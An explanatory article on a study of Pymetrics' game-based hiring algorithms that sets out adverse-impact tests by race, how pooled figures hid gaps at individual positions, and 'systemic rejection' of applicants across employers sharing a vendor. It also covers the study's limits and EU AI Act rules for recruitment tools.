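In US employment law, adverse impact means that a hiring method selects one group at a substantially lower rate than the group with the highest selection rate. Under the "four-fifths rule", the lower rate must be less than 80% of the higher one. The researchers also required the gap to be statistically significant, meaning at least 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 42 of 100 Black applicants (42%). The ratio of the two rates is

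0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70,

which is below 0.8. The model recommended 54% of all 300 applicants, so the gap in standard errors is

0.18 ÷ √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 2.9.

The position therefore shows adverse impact. If the model had recommended 12 of 20 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio would be lower, at 0.67, but the position would not count as showing adverse impact because the gap would be only about one standard error.

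The researchers ran this test on each position where enough applicants had reported their race:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

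The researchers corrected for the number of tests to limit the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without the correction, they would have found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 positions instead of 82.

The 25.87% includes applications that the models recommended, so the share that was disadvantaged is smaller. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the top group's rate, 11,513 more applications would have gone forward, or 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figure is 3.75%.

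Some accounts also confuse applications with applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, states that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but in the paper, 30.7% applied to at least one.

About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts of affected people and positions to be too low. But the measured gaps could be too large or too small if people who reported their race did better or worse at the games than those who didn't.

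Failing the test can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. US law wouldn't apply to many of these applications. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London.

### Why the pooled figures looked fair

Pymetrics' researchers had earlier found no gaps large enough to prompt legal scrutiny, but they had pooled applications for all positions. Bommasani and colleagues get the same result when they pool the applications. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

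Stanford HAI explains the problem with a vendor that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each kind of job, and the algorithm recommends them at these rates:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| Finance jobs | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

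The pooled rates are equal, but that doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) that they found roughly this pattern. But only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so reversals as large as the one in the warehouse example must have been rare.

Pooling positions can also hide large gaps in a few of them if the gaps in the rest are small. Suppose an algorithm screens applicants for ten equally popular positions. For nine of them it recommends 58% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants, and for the tenth it recommends 58% and 40%. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.92 when the positions are pooled, but 0.69 for the tenth position alone. What happened at Pymetrics seems closer to this pattern.

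US guidelines call for assessing each job separately, since employers hire for particular jobs. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms under a 2021 law, but the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from several employers. A vendor could therefore pass the audit even if many of its clients' positions would fail if audited separately.

Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study the company funded, outside researchers examined seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. A model can pass such a check and still fail later if applicants differ from the people in the test data.

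Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she pointed out that someone at the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The employees used to train each model may also not have been very diverse. She stressed that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

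### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor to screen applicants, a person may be rejected by every employer they apply to. Bommasani and colleagues call this "systemic rejection" and measured it among the roughly 534,000 people who applied for more than one Pymetrics position.

Some applicants would be rejected every time by chance alone. If three positions have rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 30%, and the decisions are independent, an applicant has a 6% chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3) of being rejected from all three. The researchers calculated this chance for the positions each person had applied to, then compared the average with the actual share of people rejected every time.

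Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had independently rejected half its applicants, the figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, but the actual rate of rejection from all positions was higher than chance for every number of applications.

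One reason is that different employers sometimes used the same model. The researchers found 42 such shared models, and anyone who applied to two employers with the same model would get the same score at both. More often, the models differed but used the same game results. Pymetrics kept these results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant throughout that time.

Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment to check whether this also happens without a shared vendor. In that experiment, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues grouped applications with the same name and other key details as one "person", and found that the share rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the extra rejections at Pymetrics may therefore be specific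 to centralised algorithmic screening.

However, Kline and colleagues had designed their applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ, and separate recruiters would often turn down the same weak ones. Suppose half of applicants have a 35% chance of rejection each time and the other half have a 65% chance. Even if every decision is independent, the share rejected by all four employers is

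(0.35⁴ + 0.65⁴) ÷ 2 = 9.7%,

almost the same as at Pymetrics.

The same assumptions give 0.7% for ten applications, well below the actual 4%. But people who have found a job usually stop applying, so those who reach ten applications may be weaker than average. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. The records show that some people faced repeated rejection, but not how much of it came from employers sharing a vendor.

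The researchers also tested what would have happened if people had applied more widely. A Pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same game results, so the company could run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications, which left an average of 145 models per person. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Because the researchers set the number of applications, this result doesn't depend on who keeps applying, but it could still reflect real differences in ability.

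### Comparison with a randomised experiment

Unlike PSG's experiment, the Pymetrics records have no human comparison group, because the algorithm assessed every applicant. Recruiters might have produced larger or smaller racial gaps for the same jobs. Stanford HAI's claim that these tools "increase racial bias" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

Bommasani and colleagues note that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, lower than the 10.6% at Pymetrics. But the two figures measure different things. Kline and colleagues measured how employers reacted to names by varying them on otherwise similar applications, while the Pymetrics figure reflects any difference in how the groups played the games. The jobs also differed.

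The records also don't show who was hired or how well they performed, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the algorithm picked good employees. PSG's data, by contrast, include job starts and retention.

The main advantage of the Pymetrics records is that they cover multiple employers. PSG's experiment could not follow an applicant to a rival firm, so it couldn't have detected repeated rejection. The records also contain the recommendations employers received, whereas PSG's applicant survey measured only whether people felt discriminated against. However, the results may not apply to a voice agent that scores interviews, since Pymetrics used games and the data end in 2022.

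Employers could get some of the benefits of an experiment by following Bana's advice to let a random subset of applicants past the algorithm. A firm that interviewed a random 5% of applicants, whatever their scores, could check whether those with low scores did worse and whether the algorithm was rejecting good applicants from one group more often than from another.

Pymetrics provided the data voluntarily. Under the agreement, it had 30 days to review the paper and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it couldn't block publication. It could also have had the paper describe any steps taken to fix the problems, but none appear there.

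Harver, which owns Pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Marketplace (2026) could not reach Pymetrics. The researchers worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

### The EU's rules for hiring systems

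The EU's AI Act classifies AI tools for recruitment as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Vendors will have to document how their high-risk systems work and take steps to detect and correct bias. The category covers systems for "recruitment or selection", so it may include an AI interviewer that doesn't score applicants.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Bommasani and colleagues and Lichtenberg give the earlier date of 2 August 2026, which the EU has since postponed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

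The amendment also lets employers, as well as vendors, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help with missing data on race, but the new provision doesn't require anyone to look for bias.
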